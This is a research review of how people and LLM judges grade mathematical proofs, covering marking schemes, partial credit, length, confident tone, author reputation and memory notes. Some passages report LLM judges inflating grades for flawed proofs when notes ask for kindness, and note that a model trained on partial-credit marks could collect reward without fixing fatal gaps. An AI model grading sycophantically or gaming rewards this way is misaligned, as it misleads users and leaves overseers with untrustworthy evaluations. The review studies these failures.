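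For GPT-5.2 Pro this gives −0.036 = 0.69q, so q is about −0.05. On this estimate the denser proofs were no better than the others, so quality doesn't explain why Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave them higher marks. The estimate would be wrong if GPT-5.2 Pro marked dense notation down just enough to cancel a real difference in quality. Other explanations also remain possible, because the proofs came from five models and covered ten subjects, and a proof's model and subject probably both affect how much notation it contains.

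An experiment that changed only the notation would avoid these problems, and the proof about 6 lends itself to one. One version could state the narrower form of its false rule in words: "If 6 divides a product, it divides one of the factors." Another could state it in symbols:

∀a, b ∈ ℤ: 6 | ab ⟹ (6 | a) ∨ (6 | b).

The symbols mean that for all whole numbers a and b, if 6 divides ab, then 6 divides a or 6 divides b. The experiment would also need both versions with 3 in place of 6, which makes the rule true. If the symbols only make the claim more precise and easier to check, judges should pass the valid proof more often and the invalid one less often. If the symbols impress judges, they should pass both proofs more often, as people did with the symmetric dots.

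Testing people on the same four proofs would distinguish between the two explanations. Readers who struggle with logical symbols should accept the symbolic proofs more often if notation intimidates them, and less often if they rely on ease of reading.

### How much presentation reveals now

Whether a judge should pay attention to polish depends on the cue validity of polish, and so on how often invalid proofs are polished too. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) study a closely related question with a benchmark called ProofRank. They gave language models 382 competition problems and compared the solutions on five measures. Three measures assess a single proof by how concise it is, how far it avoids tedious calculation and how simple its ideas are to follow. The other two assess a model's solutions together, by how varied its methods are and how well it can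 use a method on request.

One study measured conciseness by having a strong model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing its logic, and dividing the original word count by the new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were about 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions. A judge that equated length with thoroughness would credit a lot of text that the argument doesn't need.

Most of the five measures were only weakly correlated with accuracy. The most accurate models ranked first on four of them, but accuracy predicted scores less well further down the ranking. Qwen3.5-397B scored better on quality than its low accuracy would suggest, and GLM-5 did poorly on most measures despite being reasonably accurate.

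This is indirect evidence about cue validity. The correlations compare whole models, whereas a marker judges one proof at a time. The researchers also compared quality only between correct solutions, so the results don't show how polished the incorrect ones were. None of the five measures covers layout or typesetting.

Petrov and colleagues left out the incorrect solutions because they found that models often produce an elegant-looking but incorrect proof when they fail to solve a problem, and that counting these proofs would have inflated the weaker models' quality scores. They don't report how often this happened. But if wrong proofs can look good enough to distort a comparison of quality, elegance is poor evidence that a model's proof is right.

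The researchers could also change each of the three single-proof measures by changing the prompt, though this often reduced accuracy moderately. An author can therefore ask for a shorter or simpler-looking proof, but that proof may be slightly more likely to be wrong. Petrov and colleagues add that proofs full of calculation are tedious to check but often more rigorous, and less likely to skip small, important steps. A marker who prefers the more elegant of two proofs may therefore be choosing the one that omits more.

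## Completeness and matching a marking scheme

A marking scheme lists what a solution must contain, so it should help a marker resist an elegant proof that leaves something out. But it also lets the marker ask "Is every expected part present?", which is easier to answer than "Is this argument valid?" A reference solution likewise lets the marker ask "Does this look like the correct proof?" Either question can replace the one about validity, because solutions that cover everything and follow a standard route are probably valid more often than others.

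A seven-point scheme for the claim that if 6 divides n², then 6 divides n might give 1 point for writing n² as n × n, 3 for stating a result about numbers that divide a product, 2 for applying it to n × n, and 1 for the conclusion. The valid proof, through divisibility by 2 and 3, earns all seven points. The faulty proof has the same parts in the same order, so a marker who only looks for those parts will also give it seven.

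### How examiners use a scheme

Examiners do sometimes look for parts instead of following an argument. Suto and Greatorex (2006), in *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, studied the marking of GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England take at 16. Six experienced examiners marked a mathematics paper and six others marked a business studies paper, saying aloud whatever they would normally say to themselves. Suto and Greatorex identified five strategies in the recordings. One is simply confirming that a blank space is blank. The other four are more interesting:

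| Strategy | What the examiner does | A mathematics examiner using it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Compares the answer in a set place with the one in the scheme | "61.49 instead of sixty-nine pounds seventy, so no marks there" |
| Scanning | Searches the whole answer space for a particular detail | "I can see a four sixty-eight. Whoopee!" |
| Evaluating | Works out what the candidate wrote and whether it is correct | "His algebra is fine" |
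| Scrutinising | Reconstructs the reasoning behind an unexpected answer | "Ugh, yuk. What a mess" |

Suto and Greatorex link these marking strategies to the two systems in Kahneman and Frederick's account. Matching is fast and uses System 1, as does scanning for a number. Scanning for a method, such as the use of sine to find an angle, uses System 2. Evaluating and scrutinising use both systems. They also suggest that a judgment can move from System 2 to System 1 as an examiner gains expertise, or merely confidence. Several of the examiners they interviewed worried that some colleagues made this switch before they were ready.

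Matching an answer to the marking scheme is attribute substitution when the mark is for a sound method and the examiner gives it because the expected number or phrase appears. If the scheme gives a mark for writing 468, then whether the candidate wrote 468 is the target attribute, so an examiner who checks for it is not substituting anything.

*Thinking about making the right mark* (Suto, Greatorex and Nádas, 2009) provides some evidence about when matching is accurate. Researchers sorted exam questions by whether they seemed to need only matching or simple scanning, or something more. They then counted how often examiners, after training, gave exactly the same mark as the principal examiner.

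| Exam | Questions needing simple strategies | Questions needing complex strategies |
|---|---:|---:|
| GCSE mathematics | 92% | 87% |
| GCSE physics | 99% | 78% |
| AS-level biology (usually taken at 17) | 96–98% | 70–73% |

Some of the difference may have causes other than strategy. If the simple questions carried fewer marks, exact agreement on them would be easier. The gap is also smallest in mathematics, where much of it came from inexperience. Before training, graduates who had never taught or marked agreed with the principal examiner on 79% of answers to the complex mathematics questions, compared with 88% for experienced examiners. After training, both groups agreed with the principal examiner on 87%.

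Still, matching should be accurate when a scheme can list every acceptable answer and the mark depends only on the answer. This seems to hold for language models too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge to check final answers to research-level questions against reference answers. On past questions, the judge labelled 99.65% of responses correctly. It has to recognise whether two expressions are equal, but it doesn't have to follow the argument that produced them.

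There is little evidence that examiners who match more often mark mathematics worse. Greatorex and Suto (2005), in *What goes through a marker's mind?*, found no clear relationship between examiners' strategies and the reliability of their marks in either of the two subjects studied. A follow-up, *Do examiners' approaches to marking change between when they first begin marking*, found that examiners agreed more when matching was their most common strategy in English as a second language, but not in mathematics. The exam papers in the original study consisted mostly of short-answer questions worth no more than ten marks. These studies show that examiners use matching, which could lead to substitution in proof marking, but they do not show examiners passing invalid proofs because of it.

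### What a scheme adds for an LLM judge

For models the evidence is more direct, and on average it favours marking schemes. Ma and colleagues had six models grade their 435 competition proofs from 0 to 7, with and without a scheme and a reference solution. The average errors for four of the judges, in points, were:

| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
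| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

o3's marks were 0.9 points too high on average when it had neither document, and this bias disappeared when it had both. Most of the correction was to the marks for bad proofs. When experts gave a proof 0, 1 or 2, o3 without the documents marked it 1.7 points too high on average. When experts gave 5 or more, o3 gave 0.8 points more with the documents than without them. The documents therefore widened the gap between good and bad work, as a real aid to checking should. Ma and colleagues built their final judge, ProofGrader, by giving o3 both documents and taking the median of five gradings, which reduced the average error to 0.93.

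But the experts had used the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, it agreed less with the experts. So part of the gain probably came from knowing how the experts had agreed to divide the points, not from getting better at finding errors.

All six judges gave higher marks when the reference solution was added to the scheme, by between 0.3 and 0.8 points on average. This corrected a slight harshness in o3 but increased the average error of the other five. A judge that treated resemblance to the reference as a sign of correctness might behave this way. But a reference solution without a scheme lowered the marks all six gave, which that explanation does not predict.

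An instruction to follow the scheme literally made three judges stricter by 0.3 to 0.4 points. This reduced the average error of the two weaker judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, but increased o3's. All three became worse at ranking solutions to the same problem. Literal marking seems to have offset the judges' leniency without helping them tell good proofs from bad.

A judge that only has to pass or fail a proof may not need a marking scheme. Grayzel ran three cheap judges on the same 435 proofs without the schemes, and their chance-corrected agreement with the experts on pass or fail was between 0.61 and 0.73. A likely reason, from *RefGrader* (2025), is that confirming a complete solution is easier than assessing how far an incomplete one has got. A scheme is most useful for assessing incomplete solutions.

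Gonzalez and colleagues seem to have found something different when they gave GPT-5.2 Pro both of the marking schemes they had written for their university-level problems. Its grades correlated with the experts' grades at 0.69 under the scheme that allows the omissions a specialist would make, and at 0.67 under the stricter, course-based scheme, which penalises using advanced theorems without deriving them. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.13 under the first scheme and 0.14 under the second. They conclude that more detailed instructions will do little to improve judges and that improvement will have to come from training.

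But both conditions included a scheme, so the comparison doesn't conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that having one helps. The experts had graded only by the permissive scheme, so a judge that fully followed the stricter one should have agreed with them noticeably less, unless few proofs broke its extra rules. The tiny change in agreement therefore suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro mostly kept applying its own standard. The stricter scheme did have some effect on the judges, since the average marks of all five proof-writing models fell slightly under it. Gemini 3.0 Pro's, for example, fell from 0.957 to 0.926.

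### Planted errors

The proofs in these studies contain errors their writers made. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, published in October 2026, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues instead planted the errors themselves. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), chose target grades at random, and damaged each solution so that it should receive its target grade under the marking scheme. This produced 48 solutions with grades from 0 to 7.

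These solutions are useful for detecting substitution by resemblance because each began as a correct one. Even a worthless solution may keep much of the original's structure and vocabulary, so resemblance to the reference is poor evidence that a solution is correct.

Two experts graded all 48 solutions independently, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76, and then settled their disagreements. No model tested on these solutions reached 0.70 against the settled grades, even with the scheme and the reference solution. Without either, the best model reached 0.53. As with the Imperial College markers, the comparison favors the models, because only the models were compared with settled grades. The size of the gap is uncertain with only 48 solutions. Several of the models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were also well behind the best models of late 2026.

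On average, the scheme and reference raised the models' kappa by 0.06. But three models that the researchers class as small, Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 Mini and Kimi-K2.5, did worse with them. Qwen3-8B's kappa fell from 0.18 to 0.08, and its average error rose from 2.4 to 3.1 points.

Ospanov and colleagues examine one of Qwen3-8B's failures in detail. In the problem, Alice and Bob play a game in which Bob places infinitely many cities and Alice's rule decides which pairs are joined by a road. Alice wins if the roads connect all the cities and never cross. The correct answer is that Alice can always win, but the damaged solution concluded that Bob wins, and its human grade was 0.

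When Qwen3-8B graded this solution without a scheme, its average mark over 16 attempts was 0.85. A typical response called the solution fundamentally flawed and rejected the claim that the roads form a connected network without crossings. With the scheme and reference, its average over another 16 attempts was 5.75. It gave points for showing that the network is connected, that shortest paths are finite and that roads don't cross. It withheld only the points for the ending, because the solution named the wrong winner.

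The same model thus rejected two of these claims when it had to give a single mark, but credited them when the scheme listed them as items. This is hard to explain as a failure to detect any error. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the model was matching the solution's general approach to the wording of the scheme, which fits the pattern well.

The model's checking was also poor in the first verdict, although its mark was nearly correct. It objected partly on the grounds that a circle with two cities at opposite ends of a diameter has a radius of 0.5 and so has no room for a third city. But the problem only requires cities to be more than one unit apart and sets no upper limit on the distance between them, so such a circle can be large and contain many other cities. Even so, the same solution received a very different mark when the grading task changed.

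Besides supplying the scheme and a reference, the second prompt asked for points item by item instead of one overall mark, so either change could be responsible for the difference. Ospanov and colleagues also selected this case, along with five others, for having the largest differences, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

The overall results for the three small models suggest inflated marks more than confusion about which solutions were better. When they had the marking scheme and reference, all three ranked the solutions slightly more like the human graders did (measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation), but their marks were further from the correct ones.

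### Partial credit around a fatal gap

Marking by items has a problem that would remain even if the judge assessed every item carefully. Suppose a scheme has k parts. Let pᵢ be the points for part i, and let cᵢ be 1 if that part is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The mark is a sum,

p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₖcₖ,

but the proof is valid only if every cᵢ is 1, or in other words if the product

c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ

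is 1. One false step makes the product zero and takes only its own points off the sum. The faulty proof about 6 would lose the 3 points for its false rule and keep the other 4. Yet the next part applies the false rule, and the conclusion depends on it. A marker who follows these dependencies would leave only the 1 point for writing n² as n × n.

GPT-5 Mini gave this kind of credit to a solution of the USAMO's sixth problem, which is about dividing a ring of cupcakes fairly. The solution used a graph linking people to cupcakes but defined the links wrongly, and the human grade was 0. GPT-5 Mini gave no points for the definition. It gave partial credit for applying Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching one set of things to another, while noting that this step relied on the faulty graph. Its average mark was 5.6 with the scheme and reference, and 0.75 without them.

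Ospanov and colleagues think larger models avoid this mistake because they take an early error into account when grading later items. One of their own examples counts against this. Gemini 3 Pro graded a worthless solution to the same problem 16 times and gave it an average score of 5.25. It too penalised the definition but gave full credit for the two parts that depended on it.

Grading each solution 16 times with Gemini 3 Pro and taking the most common mark didn't help, because the model made much the same judgment each time. Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having the model argue for each of the eight possible grades and then assess how fair each argument was. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and its average overmarking fell from 1.4 points to 0.3. Some of this improvement may come from the method being stricter, since it chooses the lower grade when two arguments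 do equally well. With Qwen3.5-27B, the method turned overmarking of 1.8 points into undermarking of about 1.

Partial credit still makes sense. Teachers and competition juries want to reward progress, and a student who found the right plan but failed to prove a lemma has made some. One of Ma and colleagues' schemes, for another USAMO problem, gives a solution with a flawed key lemma at most 5 points out of 7. That is a reasonable mark for an argument that does not prove its theorem, but it would be a mistake to read it as "probably valid" or "nearly valid".

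A high average mark can be misleading. Human experts gave the models' university-level analysis proofs an average of about 0.88, even though many of those proofs apparently got the failing mark of 0.75. Gonzalez and colleagues describe the failing proofs as soundly structured but invalidated by a gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. A model trained to maximise such marks could earn most of the available reward without learning to close the gap.

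ProofGrader sometimes made related errors. Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions on which it had repeatedly differed from the experts by at least two points. It had overmarked some solutions that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. It also often treated fatal errors as minor gaps in justification. It undermarked solutions about as often, for example by deducting points twice for one flaw.

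### Valid proofs that take another route

A judge that goes by resemblance is also likely to reject valid proofs that look unfamiliar. The claim that 6 divides n whenever 6 divides n² has such a proof. Any integer n can be written as 6q + r, where q is an integer and r is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Dividing n² by 6 leaves the same remainder as dividing r² by 6, which is 0, 1, 4, 3, 4 or 1 respectively. This remainder is 0 only when r = 0, so if 6 divides n², then 6 divides n.

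This proof is complete, but it doesn't mention primes or use any result about dividing a product. Under a literal reading of the seven-point scheme, it would earn one point, for the conclusion, while the faulty proof could earn all seven.

Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, saw signs of this in a university course. They took 30 students' answers to a difficult five-part proof question. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built from OpenAI's o3-mini, an older and fairly small model, each marked every answer. All three chose from the same list of quality levels, and the system also had the instructor's solution.

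The two human assistants chose the same level for solution quality 87% of the time. The system agreed with the graduates 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On the fifth part, which followed on from the earlier ones, the humans agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the system only 33%.

When the human assistants disagreed with each other, often one of them had missed an error. The system disagreed with them for other reasons. It often found real mistakes but judged them more severely than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's.

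These are partly differences of standard, and it is understandable that a system demands steps students may skip if nobody has told it which ones those are. Penalising a different approach that works is harder to defend, and a grader would do this if it judged solutions by their resemblance to the reference. The study covers one question in one course with one model, so it cannot establish how common the behaviour is, though Luong and colleagues' grader also sometimes marked down correct but unconventional solutions.

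Resemblance to the reference could also explain why a single judge can be both too lenient and too harsh, as DeepSeek-V3 was on the university-level proofs. A fair test would give the same judge invalid proofs that resemble the reference and valid proofs that don't. The proofs about 6 above make one such pair, but none of these studies compares the two kinds systematically.

### Length

Length is a crude sign of completeness, because a longer solution has more room for everything the judge expects. Outside mathematics, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that LLM judges tend to rate longer answers more highly, both overall and on each quality they rated. This may be simply because the longer answers were better.

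One remedy is to make length uninformative. *JudgeBench* (2024) pairs each correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. The correct answers average 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the incorrect ones 561, so always choosing the longer answer is unlikely to help much.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) goes further by changing how often a related cue, informativeness, points to the wrong answer. Its judges chose between two answers to a question about an image. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the 32% to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly better than guessing.

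The drop implies heavy reliance on the cue. If a judge's accuracy fell from 65% to 52%, for instance, it must have been right on about 88% of the pairs in which the more informative answer was correct, and on only 16% of the others. Such a judge looks competent as long as the more informative answer is usually correct.

It isn't clear how far this applies to proofs. The closest evidence is that human graders and an automated judge disagreed over wordy graph-theory proofs, but that disagreement could have several causes. The effect of length is also harder to isolate in a proof than in an answer about a picture, because the extra sentences may supply a missing justification. The padded version of the faulty proof about 6 would avoid that problem, since nothing in the padding supports the false rule.

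## Confident tone and who the author is

The faulty proof that if 6 divides n², then 6 divides n is just as faulty when its author calls the false rule "clearly" true, when a famous number theorist wrote it, or when the marker likes the student who wrote it. These are three different cues. The assertive wording is in the text, the judge knows the author's reputation from elsewhere, and the judge's attitude to the author may have nothing to do with mathematics.

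The evidence on reputation, tone and attitude is uneven. The experiments on reputation tested professional mathematicians on mathematical arguments. Most of what we know about tone comes from financial forecasts, witness statements and chatbot answers. The evidence on attitude includes proofs, but the judges were all language models.

### Famous authors

A reader can defer to an expert on whether a theorem is true, or on whether a particular argument proves it. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos studied the second kind of deference, which is the one that matters for marking. Several of the mathematicians Weber interviewed in 2008 said they might check a step for longer before rejecting it if an expert had written it, although some education researchers had held that mathematicians judge a proof independently of its author.

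In the first experiment, 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates read three arguments online and rated how persuasive they found each one, from 0 to 100. For each argument, readers were randomly assigned to be told or not told who wrote it. One argument was Gowers's, about a million sevens in the digits of π. Another was a picture by J. E. Littlewood, which he called "the only proof needed", supporting a theorem about repeatedly applying an increasing, continuous function to a number between 0 and 1. The third was a textbook proof by induction that the nth prime is at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹.

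Two more experiments followed, with mathematicians only. Each cell gives the average rating without the author's name and then with it:

| Readers | Gowers's argument | Littlewood's picture | Formal proof |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experiment 1, mathematicians | 35.8 → 45.9 | 36.1 → 53.4 | 82.2 → 80.3 |
| Experiment 1, students | 46.1 → 50.8 | 40.8 → 34.3 | 74.1 → 75.0 |
| Experiment 2, 71 mathematicians | 27.8 → 40.0 | 39.8 → 63.5 | 78.7 → 78.7 |
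| Experiment 3, 214 mathematicians | 24.2 → 35.8 | 36.2 → 47.6 | 90.4 → 83.9 |

Gowers's name raised the mathematicians' ratings by 10 to 12 points, and Littlewood's raised them by 11 to 24. Among students, Gowers's name raised ratings by 4.7 points, which is only about one standard error, and Littlewood's had no effect on their ratings.

Naming the source of a formal proof did not raise its ratings. The induction proof came from a textbook, which might not carry enough authority, so the second experiment replaced it with a harder proof by George Pólya, who is about as eminent as the other two. Pólya's name made no difference to the average rating, but only 60 people rated that proof. Going by the standard errors, the true effect could be as large as 15 points in either direction, so this experiment can't rule out an effect the size of Gowers's. The induction proof is better evidence that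 a name doesn't help, because its named version scored lower in the third experiment, though not significantly.

People understand the question "How persuaded are you?" in different ways. A famous name might lead readers to judge how likely the claim is, rather than whether a journal should accept the argument, without changing their opinion of the argument. In the third experiment, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos therefore asked how far readers were persuaded that the claim was true, given only the information in the argument. Both names still raised the ratings.

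### Authority and uncertainty

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos explain the results with a simple model. Readers first evaluate the argument, and the author's name influences them only if they are still uncertain afterwards. Readers had little doubt left after evaluating the formal proofs, but both groups remained unsure whether Gowers's argument supported its conclusion, so his name could influence their judgment.

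Under the model, the students were indifferent to Littlewood because they were already sure that a picture doesn't count as a proof. Of the 36 students who commented on the picture, 13 said that a picture is not a proof, and one called proving things with a graph "a cardinal sin". Only 2 of the 35 mathematicians who commented said this, and 12 discussed how close the picture came to a proof.

This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result and never measured uncertainty directly. Without Littlewood's name, the students rated the picture slightly higher than the mathematicians, which is a little odd if the students had firmly ruled it out. Asking readers how sure they were of their rating, before telling them who the author was, would be a better test.

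A sensible reader would also behave as the model describes. Suppose a reader thinks an anonymous argument has a 50% chance of being sound and a famous author's has an 80% chance. If reading the argument tells them nothing, the name adds 30 percentage points. If they check it and find evidence that is 50 times more likely if the argument is sound than if it is unsound, the chances rise to 98.0% and 99.5%, and the name adds less than 2 points. If they find that the conclusion depends on a false rule, both chances fall to zero.

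So the influence of a name doesn't by itself show attribute substitution. One mathematician gave a respectable reason for trusting Gowers: a reputable author would have mentioned any contrary evidence. That reader knew they were using the name. Others perhaps did not, since many of the mathematicians who asked about the study afterwards were surprised by the results. The third experiment is the most suggestive on this point, because readers were told to use only what was in the argument and, on average, failed to do so.

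Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, argue that mathematicians sometimes become highly confident of a claim on authority, depending on how good the authority is, and that this can be appropriate. Relying on authority is probably appropriate when a mathematician wants to use a published theorem, but a marker is supposed to grade what the argument establishes.

Even then, reputation can help when a proof leaves a warrant unstated. A number theorist who wrote only "6 divides n × n, so 6 divides n" almost certainly had the correct argument in mind, while a first-year student may well have been relying on the false rule. This may partly explain why the mathematicians Miller and colleagues interviewed treated instructors' and students' gaps differently.

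None of the three experiments included an invalid proof, so they don't show that a famous name can get one accepted. The model predicts that it could if the proof were very hard or the reader short of time. An anecdote about Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, points in this direction. While experts were still checking the proof, one mathematician said that it "must be right", partly because Perelman's earlier work had been reliable. The proof was correct, so trusting Perelman's record gave the right answer. Hiding the author's name would remove this influence, along with whatever information the name carries.

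### Confident advisers and witnesses

When people know nothing else about a source, they tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the stocks given a 70% chance did rise. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in two the adviser's confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was.

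This is close to the definition of attribute substitution, because it is hard to assess how much an adviser knows but easy to tell how sure the adviser sounds.

The preference can reverse once people learn of a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) compared a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. At first people found the confident witness more credible. According to *The Psychologist*, they found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they themselves were doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude from two experiments with opposing witnesses that people treat confidence as a valid cue only until they have evidence of how well it matches accuracy.

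A marker can make the same correction. Someone who catches a student calling a false rule "well known" has good reason to look harder at every other step the student calls obvious. But a marker has to find the mistake first, whereas the researchers pointed it out in the witness experiments. A confident tone may stop the marker from looking.

Confidence doesn't impress everyone, even at the start. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference between reflective thinkers and other people disappeared when situational certainty was high, which presumably means when the matter itself allowed a confident answer. Mathematics might be such a case because, unlike a good forecast, a proof is unfinished if a crucial step is only "probably" true.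 Nearly all proofs, valid or not, therefore sound confident, so tone may be a weaker cue both for markers who trust confidence and for those who distrust it.

### Assertive wording and factual errors

The classic evidence that tone can hide errors in a language model's work is now three years old and involves no mathematics. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some answers authoritative and others cautious and uncertain. Paid online raters then marked each answer for errors, with instructions to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also checked a sample themselves, to estimate how many answers really contained errors. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the rates of factual error were:

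| Tone of the answers | Errors according to raters | Errors according to researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but those answers were probably the least accurate. A rater who ignored tone and missed most errors would have reported a low error rate in every row, but that rate would not have fallen as the answers became more assertive.

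The percentages in the researchers' column are less certain than they look. The researchers checked about 300 answers for each kind of error, spread over five sets of instructions, so each percentage is based on roughly 60 answers or fewer. They also knew what they expected to find. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, real accuracy can't easily explain the raters' low figure for the assertive answers, since nothing in the researchers' sample suggests that those answers were better.

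Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores from a separate group of raters, which matters if developers train models to earn such scores. Hosking and colleagues note that the direction of causation is unclear, because good answers may sound more assertive.

It isn't obvious how this carries over to proofs. The raters could have looked up most of the facts in a few minutes, so the target attribute was available to them. The false rule about products is just as easy to test, but the reader has to think of testing it. An expert marker is also a very different judge from an online rater. The study is decent evidence that ordinary readers check less when the text sounds sure, but weak evidence about mathematicians.

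### What predicts a model's preference

The largest study of such cues in LLM judges is *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), which used 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets, mostly conversations, summaries and instruction-following tasks. Twenty-one models chose the better answer in each pair. In separate queries, they also said which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as confidence, clarity and logical validity.

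The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts each judge's overall choices from its own attribute judgments. Each attribute gets a weight, and a large positive weight means that the judge tends to choose the answer with more of that attribute. The importance of attribute a is

Iₐ = (1/21) Σⱼ |wⱼₐ| / mⱼ,

where wⱼₐ is the weight of attribute a for judge j, and mⱼ is the average size of that judge's 87 weights. An importance of 1 is therefore average. The formula ignores signs, so an attribute that judges punish can score as high as one they reward. Harmfulness has the highest importance of all, 5.37, and judges mostly counted it against an answer.

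The last column below uses the datasets' own labels of which answer was better. It shows how often the answer with more of the attribute had the better label, for the median judge:

| Attribute | Importance | Had the better label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final-answer correctness | 3.94 | 78.8% |
| Persuasiveness | 0.94 | 70.3% |
| Confidence | 0.83 | 65.2% |
| Reasoning completeness | 0.78 | 69.3% |
| Logical validity | 0.76 | 74.9% |

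I don't think the fitted weights show that LLM judges rely slightly more on confidence than on logical validity. When several attributes overlap, the formula divides the weight among them. Validity overlaps with step correctness, internal consistency, rigor and the correctness of the final answer. Confidence also has near-synonyms, such as assertiveness, so it is hard to tell from the individual weights which of the two matters more. The weights also describe only which judgments go together, since nobody tested whether making an answer more confident changed the judges' verdicts.

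The 65.2% figure is more useful because it is a rough measure of cue validity. On these datasets, the more confident answer was labeled the better one about two times in three, so a judge that followed confidence would match the labels more often than chance. But most of the labels record what people or other models preferred, and if they like confident answers for bad reasons, the labels share that bias. The answers also aren't proofs, so the study doesn't show what a judge does with a false rule that is written confidently.

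### Following the stronger model

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, did use mathematics, but they graded solutions by the final answer rather than the validity of the argument. Each judge saw two worked solutions to a school or competition problem and said whether both, one or neither was correct. The informative cases are those with exactly one correct solution.

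In those cases, the judges did well when the correct solution came from the model that was better on the dataset overall, with accuracy sometimes close to 100%. When the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong, accuracy was often below 20%, which is lower than guessing would produce.

The researchers suspect that stronger models write more convincingly and that judges partly follow the style. To support this, they trained simple classifiers to predict the judges' verdicts from superficial features of the two solutions. Classifiers using word frequencies were 71 to 76% accurate, and those using sequences of parts of speech, such as noun-verb-adjective, were 69 to 73% accurate.

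I find this less convincing than the first result. Word frequencies include mathematical terms, which are content as well as style. On an easy dataset, most pairs contain two correct solutions, so a classifier could score well just by learning when to predict "both correct". Parts of speech might also indicate which model wrote a solution, and therefore how likely it is to be right, even if the judge ignores them.

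The first result has another possible explanation. It is unusual for a strong model to get a problem wrong that a weak model gets right, and the strong model's mistake is probably a tempting one. The judge may make the same mathematical error rather than respond to style. Rewriting the strong model's wrong solution in the weak model's style would distinguish the two explanations, but Stephan and colleagues did not change the style of any solution. The judges they tested are also far behind those of late 2026.

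### When the judge remembers the author

The clearest experiment on a judge's attitude to the author is *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, November 2026). Many AI systems now keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next, and the paper tested how these notes affect later judgments, including the grading of olympiad proofs.

In the first conversation, some users told the model about something painful, such as losing a job, asked for kindness and mentioned a hobby in which criticism hurts. Others described a setback caused by feedback that had missed errors, and complained of being reassured when they needed correcting. The model then wrote itself a note about the user. In a new conversation, it received that note and a solution from *IMO-GradingBench*, which the user presented as their own work. It graded the solution using the benchmark's four categories, which the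 researchers scored from 0 (incorrect) to 3 (correct). They compared these grades with the same model's grades without a note.

Notes about kindness led two of the five Claude models tested to grade flawed proofs higher, on average by 0.18 of a category for Opus 4.7 and 0.11 for Opus 4.8. A rise of 0.18 is equivalent to 18 in every 100 flawed proofs moving up one category. Some of those moves may only be from incorrect to partial, so the false acceptance rate could have risen by much less. Notes about rigor led all five models to grade strong proofs lower, by as much as 0.21 for Opus 4.8. All five also marked down completely correct proofs.

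This design is stronger than the previous two because only the note changed, while the proof and the statement that the user had written it stayed the same.

This may not be substitution, though. About 92% of the notes about rigor contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, so a model that marked harshly may have been following what it took to be an instruction. That would be a change of standard, although a completely correct proof shouldn't lose marks under any sensible standard. About 48% of the notes about kindness contained such a rule, and a model given one could have found the flaw and then softened the grade, as a teacher might with a discouraged student. Here too, asking the model about the faulty step afterwards would help show whether it had noticed the flaw.

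The other tasks suggest that softening also affects judgments of whether an answer is right. When users presented incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, Sonnet 4.6 endorsed 22.0% of them without a note and 29.3% with a note about kindness. Opus 4.7 endorsed 15.6% and 21.8%, respectively. The largest effect was outside mathematics, where notes about rigor made Opus 4.7 claim to find flaws in about 60% of 40 sound everyday arguments, up from about 1%.

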